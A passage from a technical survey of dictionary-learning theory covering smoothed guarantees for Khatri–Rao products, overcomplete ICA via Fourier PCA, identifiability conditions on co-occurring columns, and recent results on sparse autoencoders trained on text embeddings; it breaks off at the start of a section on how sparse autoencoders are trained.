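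| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018, ℓ equal factors | Gaussian, shared by all factors | (1 − δ)n^ℓ/ℓ! | (ρ/n)^ℓ/√m | m·exp(−Ω(δn)) |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2024, two factors | Gaussian, separate for each factor | A constant times n² | Inverse polynomial | exp(−n/192) |

### Higher-order lifts and a corrected proof

The main theorem of the 2024 paper concerns matrices in which every column shares noise with many others. Take a perturbed n-by-m matrix Ũ and form the symmetric products ũᵢ⊗ũⱼ + ũⱼ⊗ũᵢ for all pairs of its columns, including pairs of a column with itself. This is the second-order *lift* of Ũ, and lifts of order d use products of d columns. Now project the lift onto a fixed subspace that contains a constant fraction of the dimensions of the symmetric tensors. If m is at most a small constant times n, the projected lift has least singular value at least of order ρ^d/n^(3d/2), except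 with exponentially small probability. (The paper adds noise of variance ρ² to each entry instead of ρ²/n, and therefore states the bound as ρ^d/n^d.)

An earlier version of the manuscript had an error in the proof of this theorem. Bob Guo and Tanmay Sinha found it and are now coauthors. According to the error notice in the current version, the new proof recovers the theorem and two of its applications.

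The usual leave-one-out argument removes one column of the lift at a time, while the new proof removes a symmetric test tensor z⊗z for a unit vector z. The lift sends z⊗z to Ũz⊗Ũz, where Ũz is a single perturbed vector. The image of any tensor orthogonal to z⊗z is a sum of products in which at least one factor is Ũv, with v orthogonal to z. Gaussian noise in orthogonal directions is independent, so Ũv does not depend on the noise in Ũz. The other factor may depend on it, so the proof allows that factor to be any vector in n-dimensional space. The resulting subspace is larger but still has at most (m − 1)n dimensions, which is small compared with n². The 2018 bound for symmetric powers then applies.

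One of the recovered applications is an algorithm that certifies that a perturbed subspace of matrices is far from every rank-one matrix. In quantum information, this shows that every state in the subspace is entangled. The fourth-order decomposition algorithms instead search a subspace that does contain rank-one matrices, and Bhaskara and colleagues say it is unclear how to define a smoothed model for that version of the problem. The other application is *subspace clustering*, the task of finding several hidden subspaces from data points that each lie in one of them. The paper proves two conjectures that an existing algorithm's smoothed guarantee depended on.

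The earlier version also claimed a third application, a smoothed guarantee for recovering quadratic polynomials from the sum of their cubes, using an algorithm by Bafna, Hsieh, Kothari and Xu. The claim relied on three propositions, and the proof of one was wrong. The notice states that the claim is not established, although an overview later in the same manuscript still describes it as a contribution. The algorithm is therefore still known to tolerate inverse-polynomial error when the quadratics are fully random, but only inverse-exponential error when they are perturbed.

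## Independent component analysis with a perturbed mixing matrix

A small perturbation makes the Khatri–Rao powers of a dictionary well conditioned, but a learner can use this only if it has a tensor in which each term contains a single column. When several columns are active, the moments of y = Ax also contain cross terms. If the entries of x are independent, the learner can remove the cross terms by using *cumulants*, which are moments with certain products of lower-order moments subtracted.

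*Independent component analysis*, or ICA, recovers A from y = Ax when the coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian. Engineers use it to separate signals that arrive at their sensors mixed, so they call A the mixing matrix. They call the problem underdetermined when there are more signals than sensors, which is the overcomplete case. ICA does not require sparse coefficients, but it fits dictionary learning with sparse coefficients well if each column is active independently of the others.

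### From moments to cumulants

The *characteristic function* of a random variable x is φ(t) = E[e^(itx)], where i is the imaginary unit. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions, so the logarithms add. The cumulants of x are the coefficients in the power series of log φ, apart from fixed constants, so they add too. For a variable with mean zero, the second cumulant is the variance and the fourth is

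cum₄(x) = E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])².

Multiplying x by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. For a Gaussian variable, every cumulant after the second is zero.

For any direction u, the number u·y is the sum of (u·Aⱼ)xⱼ over all columns. If the coefficients are independent, then

cum₄(u·y) = Σⱼ cum₄(xⱼ)(u·Aⱼ)⁴.

The right-hand side is the value in direction u of the tensor Σⱼ cum₄(xⱼ) Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ, which has one rank-one term per column of A. The learner can estimate this tensor because the left-hand side can be estimated from the second and fourth moments of the data.

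Suppose each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, and is then +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its second and fourth moments both equal p, so its fourth cumulant is p − 3p². At p = 0.01 this is 0.0097, which is small only because the coefficient is rarely nonzero. If we rescale the coefficient to have variance one, the fourth cumulant becomes 1/p − 3 = 97. The fourth cumulant is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable with variance one, so sparse coefficients are very far from Gaussian.

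The columns stand out because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian, while a single sparse coefficient is not. For example, with a dictionary of 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and p = 0.01, about 328 columns are active in each sample. The rescaled fourth cumulant of u·y is then about 0.009 in a typical direction u and about 1.2 along a column.

The fourth cumulant can also vanish for a variable that is not Gaussian. At p = 1/3, p − 3p² is zero, so a method that uses only fourth cumulants gives no information about the columns. The sixth cumulant, p − 15p² + 30p³, is then −0.22 and still carries information. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, only Gaussian variables have finitely many nonzero cumulants, so a non-Gaussian variable always has a nonzero cumulant of some higher order. Two independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance have a joint distribution that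 is unchanged by any rotation, so no amount of data can distinguish their columns from rotated mixtures of the two.

### Fourier PCA

Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave what they believe was the first polynomial-time algorithm for underdetermined ICA. Earlier methods with proofs covered square, invertible dictionaries. They transform the data to have identity covariance, which makes the dictionary's columns perpendicular, and then look for the directions that locally maximise or minimise the fourth moment. The columns of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be made perpendicular, because there are more than n of them and n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

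Fourier PCA works with ψ(u) = log E[e^(iu·y)], the logarithm of the characteristic function of the data. Independence splits ψ into a sum with one term per column, ψ(u) = Σⱼ ψⱼ(Aⱼ·u), where ψⱼ is the same function for the coefficient xⱼ alone. Differentiating d times gives the tensor

Σⱼ ψⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾(Aⱼ·u) Aⱼ⊗Aⱼ⊗…⊗Aⱼ,

which has d indices. At u = 0 and d = 4, this is the fourth-cumulant tensor. At other points the components are the same but their weights change, and they usually change by different amounts for different columns. For the sparse ±1 coefficients with small p, the weight of column j in the fourth derivative is about p cos(Aⱼ·u).

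The algorithm takes an even d and compares two such tensors.

1. Draw two random points α and β from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero.
2. Estimate the d-th derivative tensors of ψ at α and at β.
3. Flatten each tensor into a square matrix with n^(d/2) rows. The two matrices are B D_α Bᵀ and B D_β Bᵀ, where B is the Khatri–Rao power of A with d/2 factors, and D_α and D_β are diagonal matrices of weights.
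4. Restrict both matrices to the m-dimensional space that the columns of B span, and multiply the one for α by the inverse of the one for β. The eigenvectors of the product give the columns of B, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the weights.
5. Each eigenvector is a complex multiple of a tensor power of some Aⱼ. Remove the complex factor, find the nearest rank-one tensor, and read off Aⱼ.

Fourier PCA and simultaneous diagonalisation of a single tensor both compare two weighted matrices. Simultaneous diagonalisation uses up one index to form them, whereas Fourier PCA gets them from two evaluation points, so all d indices remain available for the Khatri–Rao products.

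To estimate the derivatives, the algorithm averages products of coordinates of y, weighting each sample by e^(iu·y). At fourth order, the formula for one entry combines up to 48 products of such averages, counting repeats. The complex weights all have absolute value 1. With real weights e^(u·y), the averages might not exist for heavy-tailed data, and the algorithm might have to estimate exponentially large quantities. When d = 2 and the dictionary is square, the method reduces to principal component analysis of the reweighted data, which explains its name.

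The second evaluation point lets Fourier PCA recover the three arrows in the plane, which their fourth-cumulant tensor alone does not determine. For independent sparse coefficients with p = 0.01, α = (1, 0) and β = (1, 1), the eigenvalues for d = 4 are about 1, 0.95 and 3.6, and recovery succeeds because they are distinct. The additional information comes from cumulants above the fourth, which affect the fourth derivatives everywhere except at zero.

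### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem of Goyal and colleagues assumes columns of length one and has three substantive conditions.

- The columns of B, the Khatri–Rao power with d/2 factors, are linearly independent, so that the least singular value of B is above zero.
- Each coefficient has a cumulant of some order above d and below a known bound r that is at least Δ in absolute value.
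- Certain moments of the coefficients are bounded.

The algorithm then recovers every column to within ε, up to sign, with probability at least 3/4. For fixed d and r, the number of samples and the running time are polynomial in m, the moment bounds, 1/Δ, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest singular value of B. Repeating the algorithm and combining the answers raises the success probability.

For d = 4, the condition on B allows up to n(n + 1)/2 columns. The combined coordinate and Hadamard bases from an earlier section have only 2n columns, but Fourier PCA needs d = 6 for them because their second Khatri–Rao power is linearly dependent. Some finite d works whenever no two columns are parallel. Unlike Kruskal's condition, the condition on B is easy to check for a given matrix and d, because it requires computing only one singular value.

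The condition on higher cumulants keeps the eigenvalues apart. Near zero, the weight of column j is close to a polynomial in Aⱼ·u whose coefficients are the cumulants of xⱼ from order d upward. If all the cumulants above d vanished, the weight would not depend on u. A nonzero higher cumulant makes the polynomial vary, and Goyal and colleagues prove that a polynomial of a Gaussian variable is unlikely to fall very close to any particular value. Since no two columns are parallel, Aⱼ·u is still partly random after we fix u along another column, and this separates the two columns' weights.

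The polynomial approximation holds only at evaluation points close to zero, where the weights hardly vary. The gaps between eigenvalues are therefore very small, so the theorem requires an enormous number of samples. For sparse ±1 coefficients and d = 4, the lowest usable cumulant is the sixth, so r = 7. With 32,768 columns, a single factor in the explicit bound already exceeds 10¹⁷⁴. The algorithm may work with far fewer samples, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee at this scale.

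The guarantee also covers data of the form y = Ax + η, where η is independent Gaussian noise with an unknown covariance matrix Σ. The noise adds the quadratic term −½uᵀΣu to ψ(u), and the third and higher derivatives of this term are zero. For d of at least 4, the noise therefore affects only the accuracy of the estimates. Other kinds of noise have higher cumulants that do not vanish in this way.

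#### How much independence the proof uses

Goyal and colleagues state that d-wise independence of the coefficients is enough, meaning that any d of them are independent. However, their detailed model and proofs assume full independence, and the weaker condition does not by itself remove the cross terms. Take five random signs, the fifth of which is the product of the other four. Any four of them are independent, but the logarithm of their joint characteristic function has mixed derivative i·tan(t) in the first four variables at (0, 0, 0, 0, t). When this is nonzero, it adds a cross term between four different columns, so the proof would need a further argument to cover such coefficients.

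At t = 0 the cross term disappears, so four-wise independence is enough for methods that use only the fourth-cumulant tensor, such as FOOBI, which searches for rank-one matrices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the original analysis of FOOBI assumed exact cumulants and gave no bound on the number of samples. Robust versions came later. Besides the two described earlier, Vijayaraghavan cites a 2019 spectral algorithm for fourth-order tensors by Hopkins, Schramm and Shi. These methods need nonzero fourth cumulants, so they fail for the sparse coefficients with p = 1/3, whereas Fourier PCA can still use the sixth cumulant.

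### Perturbing the mixing matrix

The theorem becomes a smoothed guarantee once a perturbation ensures that B is well conditioned. For d = 4, Goyal and colleagues start with any matrix with n(n − 1)/2 columns and add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every entry, which corresponds to ρ = σ√n. The least singular value of the second Khatri–Rao power is then at least σ² divided by a power of n, except with probability one over a power of n. A similar result holds for higher powers.

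Bhaskara and colleagues noted this weakness in 2013, and their 2018 bound for Khatri–Rao powers with shared noise removes it. Combining that bound with the theorem of Goyal and colleagues gives a smoothed guarantee for overcomplete ICA. The perturbation fails with exponentially small probability, but the guarantee still covers only independent coefficients.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

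Even with independent coefficients, perturbing the columns helps little when the dimension is very low. In the plane, the symmetric tensors of order q form a space of only q + 1 dimensions, so a dictionary of 100 columns needs a Khatri–Rao power with at least 99 factors, and Fourier PCA needs derivatives of order 198. In 100 dimensions, two factors and fourth derivatives are enough for up to 5,050 columns in general position.

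*The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to mixtures of Gaussian distributions. Each sample comes from one of m Gaussian components, and the learner wants to recover their means. Anderson and colleagues show that this is possible in polynomial time even when m is any fixed power of n, provided that the components share a known covariance matrix and the means satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality" because the problem gets easier as n grows.

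Their method turns the mixture into an ICA problem. The learner picks a number from a Poisson distribution, draws that many samples from the mixture, and adds them. The numbers of samples from the different components are then independent Poisson variables. The total is Ax plus Gaussian noise, where the columns of A are the component means and x holds the counts. The amount of noise depends on how many samples the learner added, but the covariance is known, so the learner can add more noise to bring it to a fixed level. All the cumulants of a Poisson variable equal its mean, so the condition on higher cumulants holds for every order.

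No comparable algorithm exists in low dimension, because some large mixtures with different means have almost the same distribution. Anderson and colleagues show that the distance between two such distributions in n dimensions can be as small as exp(−M^(1/n)), ignoring lower-order factors, where M sets the size of the mixtures. If M is 10,000, M^(1/n) is 10,000 in one dimension, 100 in two and about 2.5 in ten. When the distance is exponentially small, a learner needs exponentially many samples to tell the mixtures apart, however much computing time it has. *Geometric Methods for Robust Data Analysis in High Dimension* (2017) describes how the same conversion turns these mixtures into hard cases for ICA, so underdetermined ICA in low dimension also requires exponentially many samples in some cases.

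### What perturbing the columns cannot repair

A perturbation changes the columns and has no effect on how the coefficients depend on one another. Suppose the signs are still independent but the supports are not. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that columns 1 and 2 are active, and let p₁₂ be the probability that both are. The fourth cumulant of u·y then contains the additional term

6(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)(u·A₁)²(u·A₂)².

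The factor 6 counts the ways to arrange two copies of A₁ and two of A₂ in a fourth-order tensor, so each arrangement has weight p₁₂ − p₁p₂. This weight is zero if the supports are independent. If both columns have p = 0.01 and always occur together, it is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, slightly more than the 0.0097 on the terms to be recovered. Even if each column is active in only half the samples that contain the other, the weight is 0.0049. The smoothed theorems tolerate only errors that are a small fraction of the terms to be recovered, so a cross term of this size is too large to count as noise.

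The cross term also damages the structure that the algorithms rely on. With independent supports, the matrices AⱼAⱼᵀ span the column space of the flattened tensor. The cross term adds A₁A₂ᵀ + A₂A₁ᵀ to this space, which then contains xxᵀ for every vector x in the plane of A₁ and A₂. A search for rank-one matrices therefore can't distinguish the two true columns from other vectors in the plane. Perturbing A₁ and A₂ slightly tilts the plane but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

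Not all dependence is harmful. Suppose each sample has exactly k active columns, and every set of k columns is equally likely. The supports are dependent, because one active column leaves less room for the others, but p₁₂ is the same for every pair. In that case

E[(u·y)⁴] − 3(p₁₂/p²)(E[(u·y)²])² = (p − 3p₁₂) Σⱼ (u·Aⱼ)⁴.

Changing the amount subtracted from the fourth moment therefore removes all the cross terms at once, and the smoothed fourth-order algorithms still apply as long as p − 3p₁₂ is not too close to zero. This correction works because the same number describes the dependence between each pair. If pairs co-occurred at different rates, the correction would require those rates for columns the learner has not yet found.

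The sum-of-squares theorem of Ma and colleagues that keeps the cross terms allows rates to differ within limits. For ±1 coefficients that are all equally likely to be active, its condition means that when one column is active, any other given column is active with at most a small constant probability. This covers many weakly dependent supports, with or without a perturbation, but excludes columns that usually occur together.

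No smoothed guarantee can cover every pattern of dependence. Suppose the adversary picks two perpendicular unit columns, A₁ and A₂, which are always active together with independent signs. After the perturbation, each nonzero sample is equally likely to be ±(Ã₁ + Ã₂) or ±(Ã₁ − Ã₂). Suppose instead that the adversary picks the columns (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and (A₁ − A₂)/√2 and makes exactly one active at a time, with coefficient ±√2. As in the decoupling argument, the sum and difference of the two perturbations are independent, so after dividing by √2 they have the same joint distribution as the perturbations themselves. Both choices therefore produce data with the same distribution, for any ρ, even though their unperturbed columns differ by 45 degrees.

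No number of samples is enough to determine which dictionary the adversary chose. Any guarantee for dependent supports must therefore restrict how columns co-occur. The semirandom model, for example, requires some of the samples to have random supports.

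## Which patterns of co-occurrence determine the dictionary

Random supports are enough to determine a dictionary, but if we ignore running time, much weaker conditions on which columns appear together are also enough.

### Two columns that always appear together

In the last section's example, two perpendicular columns, A₁ and A₂, were always active together with random signs. Their sum and difference explained the same samples with one fewer active column, so a learner that looks for the sparsest explanation will choose the wrong dictionary.

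The same mistake can occur when the columns sometimes appear alone. Let B₁ and B₂ be the sum and difference of A₁ and A₂, scaled to length one, and let q be the fraction of samples containing A₁ or A₂ that contain both. Many dictionary-learning methods minimise the sum of the absolute coefficients. In these samples, the coefficients on A₁ and A₂ add 1 + q to that sum on average. The coefficients on B₁ and B₂ always add √2, because a sample with both true columns uses one new column with coefficient ±√2, and a sample with only one true column uses both new columns with coefficients ±1/√2. The wrong dictionary therefore has the smaller sum whenever q is above about 0.41.

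Knowing the scale of the coefficients can resolve the ambiguity. If every column has length one and every coefficient is ±1, the learner can reject B₁ and B₂ because they need coefficients of ±√2. The learner can't reject them on this basis if coefficients may vary in size.

### Why triples are enough and pairs are not

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that, when the coefficients are independent random signs, it is enough for every three columns to appear together now and then. Their theorem has three conditions:

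- Every triple of columns is active together in at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of the samples.
- The dictionary is (k, δ)-RIP, with δ at most one over a power of log m.
- The sparsity k is at most n divided by a power of log m.

The supports can otherwise be arbitrary. Polynomially many samples then determine every column to within inverse-polynomial error, up to order and sign, even if each sample contains a small error. The algorithm in the proof tries every direction in a fine grid on the unit sphere, which takes exponential time. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under these conditions.

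The proof relies on a test that accepts a unit vector z only if its inner product with nearly every sample is close to 0 or ±1, as it would be for a true column. If a sample's inner product with z is close to 1, flipping the sign of its active coefficient on a column Aᵢ gives an equally likely sample and changes the inner product by 2|αᵢ|, where αᵢ is the inner product of z with Aᵢ. The new value is close to 0 or ±1 only if |αᵢ| is close to 0, 1/2 or 1. If |αᵢ| is close to 1, z is close to a true column. A separate probability argument rules out vectors whose inner products with the samples come from many small αᵢ.

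The remaining vectors have several αᵢ near ±1/2. At most four αᵢ can be near ±1/2, because RIP keeps the sum of the αᵢ² over any k columns close to 1 or below. If there are three or four, some samples contain at least three of the corresponding columns. With exactly three active, the inner product is close to ±1/2 or ±3/2, and with four it is sometimes close to ±2, so z fails the test. If there are only two, the learner averages the samples whose inner product with z is close to 1. The average is close to A₁ + A₂, up to signs, and has length about √2, whereas a true column would give an average of length 1. This difference in length is how the theorem can cover two columns that always appear together.

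Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also prove that having every pair of columns appear together is not enough. In their counterexamples, the misleading vectors have inner products of 1/2 with two active columns. An example with four columns shows how this can happen. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ be the coordinate vectors of four-dimensional space. Each sample has exactly two active columns, all six pairs are equally likely, and the signs are independent. Now define

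B₁ = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)/2,
B₂ = (A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)/2,
B₃ = (A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)/2,
B₄ = (A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)/2.

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and each is 60 degrees from every coordinate vector or its negative. But A₁ + A₂ = B₁ + B₂ and A₁ − A₂ = B₃ + B₄. Likewise, each of the 24 possible samples is a combination of two of the B's with coefficients ±1, and all 24 combinations are equally likely. The two dictionaries therefore produce the same distribution, with the same sparsity and coefficient values. Replacing A₄ with −A₄ in the four formulas gives a third dictionary that also produces this distribution.

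A sample with three active columns would distinguish dictionary A from dictionary B, because A₁ + A₂ + A₃ equals (3B₁ + B₂ + B₃ − B₄)/2, which needs four active columns of B and fractional coefficients.

We can embed these four columns as a block in a dictionary of any size. Suppose exactly two of them are active in every sample, as before, and the other columns are active independently. Every pair of columns then appears together in some samples, and the only triples that never do are the four inside the block. RIP doesn't help, because replacing the A's with the B's only rotates the dictionary within the block. The example also fits the last section's formula for supports of fixed size, where the useful part of the fourth moment has weight p − 3p₁₂. Here p = 1/2 and p₁₂ = 1/6, so the weight is zero.

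Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan call the triples condition arguably minimal. This is fair if they mean that pairs cannot replace triples, but some dictionaries can be determined without the condition. In the example of the three arrows with one active at a time, no two columns ever appear together, and the data still determine all three.

The condition also requires many samples when the dictionary is large. With 32,768 columns there are about 5.9 × 10¹² triples, and a sample with 50 active columns contains 19,600 of them, so seeing every triple once requires at least 300 million samples. The theorem's bound is far larger, since it grows like knm/(η³q₀), where η is the target error and q₀ is the fraction of samples that contain the rarest triple. For uniformly random supports in 4,096 dimensions and η = 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10²¹ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

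### Seeing a column without its usual companions

When coefficients vary in size, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan use a different condition. The values must be independent and symmetric about zero, with absolute values between 1 and a constant C and a non-negligible chance of being close to 1. For every column i and every set T of other columns whose size is at most a fixed power of log m, some fraction of the samples must contain i and nothing from T. This fraction can again be as small as inverse-polynomial. Under the same kind of RIP and sparsity conditions as before, polynomially many samples determine the dictionary.

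Two columns that always appear together violate this condition, as they should now that coefficients of ±√2 are allowed. The block of four also violates it, because A₁ never appears without one of the other three.

Random supports satisfy the condition easily. With 32,768 columns and 50 active at a time, at least 85% of the samples that contain a given column avoid any particular set of 100 others. This bound requires only approximate independence between pairs of columns. A modest number of random samples therefore meets the condition for the whole data set, whatever supports the adversary chooses for the rest. A random sample contains a given column and avoids 100 particular others about 0.13% of the time, roughly 400,000 times as often as it contains a given triple.

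Samples that use only some of a group of columns are less informative about the individual columns when the group is closer together. *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning* (Guan-Ju Peng, 2026) studies a block of nearly identical columns separated by a small distance s, with noisy data and Gaussian coefficients on the active columns. If the whole block is always active, rotating it does not change the distribution of the data at the centre of the model, so the individual columns remain undetermined. Samples that use only part of the block do depend on its orientation, but very weakly. With N samples, the information about the orientation is of order Ns⁶.

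At s = 0.1 the learner needs on the order of a million samples, ignoring constants, and halving s multiplies that number by 64. If the same rate applied to two identical columns after a perturbation with ρ = 0.01, separating them would take around 10¹¹ samples. The sample count is still polynomial in 1/ρ, so it is consistent with the smoothed guarantees, but it suggests that learning after a small perturbation can require very many samples even with suitable supports.

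### Recovering columns by intersecting spans

Other uniqueness theorems do not assume random signs or any particular distribution of the coefficients. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, credit Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein; Hillar and Sommer; and Garfinkle and Hillar with proving that sufficiently varied coefficients make a dictionary the only one of its size and sparsity that fits the data. These theorems can require a lot of data. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan point out that earlier deterministic results required every possible support to occur at least once, which takes on the order of mᵏ samples. In the earlier example of 100 columns with 10 active, there are 17 trillion possible supports but only 161,700 triples.

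Such results rest on a geometric argument. Suppose any 2k columns of the dictionary are linearly independent, and so are any 2k columns of a competing dictionary B, which has m columns and also represents each sample with k of them. Samples with support S lie in the k-dimensional span of the columns in S. B has only (m choose k) possible supports, so among (k − 1)(m choose k) + 1 samples with support S, at least k must have the same support in B. If those k samples are linearly independent, the two supports have the same span.

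Once the spans match, we can intersect them. The spans of two supports meet exactly in the span of the columns they share. If several supports share only column i, their spans meet in a single line, and both dictionaries must have a column on that line. For example, the planes spanned by {A₁, A₂} and {A₁, A₃} meet in the line through A₁.

This argument doesn't require every support. If 100 columns are arranged in a circle, the 100 supports made up of ten consecutive columns are enough, because the support that begins with column i and the one that ends with it share only column i. However, the counting step still requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ samples from each support.

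The intersection argument fails in the two counterexamples for different reasons. If A₁ and A₂ always appear together, every span that contains one contains the other, so intersecting these spans never leaves anything smaller than a plane. In the block of four, the supports have suitable intersections, but the coefficients are too restricted. Samples with support {1, 2} lie on two lines, and B represents each line with a different support. If the coefficients varied continuously, the samples would fill the plane and the argument would work.

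#### Dictionaries of the wrong size

A learner rarely knows the true number of columns, m. Peng and colleagues extend uniqueness to competing dictionaries of other sizes, for coefficients that are never negative. They call the coefficients *rich* if, for every support of size k, the coefficient vectors with that support do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. With rich coefficients, any competing dictionary that represents every input exactly and satisfies the lower half of the RIP inequality for its own sparsity needs at least k active columns for some inputs. If it has even one column fewer than m, it needs at least 2k for some inputs. For k of at least 2, no finite data set has rich coefficients, since finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

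A second theorem allows for approximation. It concerns a learned dictionary with m′ columns, fewer than the true m, whose expected squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The data must satisfy three conditions:

- Every sample has exactly k active columns.
- Whenever column i is active, any other given column is inactive with probability at least some fixed ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the size of a perturbation.)
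- Given the support, the coefficients have a joint density on the cube (0, 1)ᵏ that is bounded above and below.

Let pᵢ be the probability that column i is active, and let T be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m′ most common columns. The learned dictionary then contains a close approximation to every column whose pᵢ is at least a constant times T. So a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common columns rather than only mixtures of columns. If pᵢ falls off like 1/i², the number of columns guaranteed to be recovered grows like √m′.

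The proof first shows that if the learned dictionary approximates the samples with support S well, one of its own supports must have nearly the same span. This needs proof because the learned dictionary could use different supports for different parts of the span. The argument relies on RIP, which prevents the learned coefficients from changing much between nearby points. Peng and colleagues start with a ball inside the span and find a learned column with a sizeable coefficient at one point. They shrink the ball until that column is active throughout it, then repeat with a point far from the span of the learned columns found so far. After k rounds, a single learned support covers the remaining ball. The second step intersects the spans of the supports containing column i. These supports have no other column in common, because every other column is sometimes absent when i is active.

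Shrinking the ball k times makes the constants extreme. For k = 32, the smallest sparsity in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the bounds in the proof apply to a column only if it is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as common as all the omitted columns combined. A real dictionary would meet this condition only if it omitted almost nothing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and in their simulations sparse autoencoders recover a much larger share of the columns than it guarantees. The theorem identifies a mechanism but doesn't predict how many columns a real dictionary will contain.

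The table compares the conditions.

| Result | Supports | Coefficients | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, random signs | Every triple appears together | Independent, ±1 | All columns, from polynomially many samples |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, general values | Each column appears without any given small set of others | Independent and symmetric, with sizes between 1 and C | All columns, from polynomially many samples |
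| Earlier deterministic results | Every support of size k occurs | Sufficiently varied, with no assumed distribution | All columns, from about mᵏ samples |
| Peng and colleagues, approximate version | Exactly k active; each column appears without any given other | Nonnegative, with a joint density bounded above and below | The most common columns, with no bound on the number of samples |

#### Parents and children

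Hierarchies violate the condition that each column sometimes appears without any given other. If one column stands for "animal" and another for "dog", the second may never be active without the first. Let i be the parent and j the child. For any λ ≥ 0,

xᵢAᵢ + xⱼAⱼ = (xᵢ + λxⱼ)Aᵢ + xⱼ(Aⱼ − λAᵢ).

The right-hand side uses as many columns as the left, and its coefficients are nonnegative and are nonzero on exactly the same samples. Any multiple of the parent can therefore be subtracted from the child, so the child's direction is not determined. Every support that contains the child also contains the parent, so the spans of these supports determine only the plane containing both.

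Peng and colleagues prove that the learner can still recover which samples each column is active on. In their model, each parent appears with exactly one of two children, and both children must occur often enough. If the family is also common enough, a learned dictionary has a separate column for the parent and for each child, each active on nearly the same samples as the original. This may be enough for detecting a concept, but it is not enough for using the child's direction itself, for example by adding it to an activation.

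### Testing the predictions on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from their theorems and test them on sparse autoencoders. They train the autoencoders on embeddings of about 90 million texts, produced by a Gemini model (3,072 dimensions) and a Nemotron model (4,096 dimensions). The dictionaries have between 512 and 131,072 columns, with 32 to 128 active per text.

One prediction is that common columns in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-column dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. Another prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data share the columns that are common in both data sets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across data sets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. A third is that large dictionaries contain both parents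 and children. The average score for detecting known hierarchies, such as cities within regions, was highest at one of the two largest sizes.

Some parents disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. A column for words beginning with "a" did this in the Gemini dictionaries. The effect did not occur when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active columns as the largest ones, so too low a sparsity setting may have caused it.

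These results are evidence against the view that sparse autoencoders learn arbitrary directions, but only indirect evidence about the hidden dictionary. Peng and colleagues did not check the conditions on supports and densities, and stability can arise even when those conditions fail. For example, if two columns always appeared together, every learned dictionary might contain their sum.

The definition of a match is also loose, because two directions match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The sum of two perpendicular columns has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so such a mixture could count as a match for either one. Keeping only pairs with no other possible partner barely changes the comparison across data sets, where the range becomes 25% to 57%, so these mixtures probably do not explain most of those matches.

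### Supports chosen with knowledge of the dictionary

Even when the data determine the dictionary, it may be hard to tell which columns are active in a sample. The inner product of Aᵢ with y is xᵢ plus the *interference*, which is the sum of (Aᵢ·Aⱼ)xⱼ over the other active columns. How fast the interference grows with k depends on how the support is chosen.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a random Gaussian dictionary with uniformly random supports that are independent of the columns, and with every active coefficient equal to 1. The inner products between different columns are then as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. The interference is typically about √(k/n), which is about 0.11 for n = 4,096 and k = 50.

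They derive the number of dimensions at which simple threshold units can read such a vector without errors. If each unit only has to detect one column, their general formula gives

n ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))².

For 32,768 columns with 50 active, the formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, so 4,096 should be enough, though the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and m. Detecting every pair of active columns with one unit per pair takes about 8,400 dimensions if all the outputs must be correct with high probability, and about 8,700 if the expected number of errors must also be close to zero. The second standard requires more because units for different pairs share columns, so one unusually large interference term can cause many errors at once. This raises the expected number of errors even if it rarely happens.

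The cancellation can fail if an adversary sees the dictionary before choosing the supports. Suppose the adversary wants an inactive column A₁ to look active, and activates the 50 columns that have the largest inner products with it. In a random dictionary of this size, those inner products average about 0.05. They are all positive, so they add up to about 2.5, more than the 1 that an active column would contribute by itself. Doubling k to 100 raises the total to about 4.8, whereas for random supports the interference would increase by only a factor of √2.

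Random signs remove most of this effect. If the same 50 columns have independent coefficients of ±1, the interference is typically about 0.36. By RIP, the squared inner products of Aᵢ with any k − 1 other columns add up to at most 2δ + δ², so with random signs the typical interference is at most √(2δ + δ²), whichever support the adversary picks. If the adversary could choose the signs too, the interference could be larger by a factor of about √k.

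The identifiability theorems of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan can allow supports chosen with full knowledge of the dictionary because the signs are still random. Many sparse autoencoders have nonnegative codes, whose contributions cannot cancel through random signs.

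## What is proved about sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models, rather than the tensor algorithms that have smoothed guarantees. The few theorems about SAEs are recent and make different assumptions.

### How training works

An SAE encodes an activation y as a list of M codes,

z = σ(W(y − b) + c),

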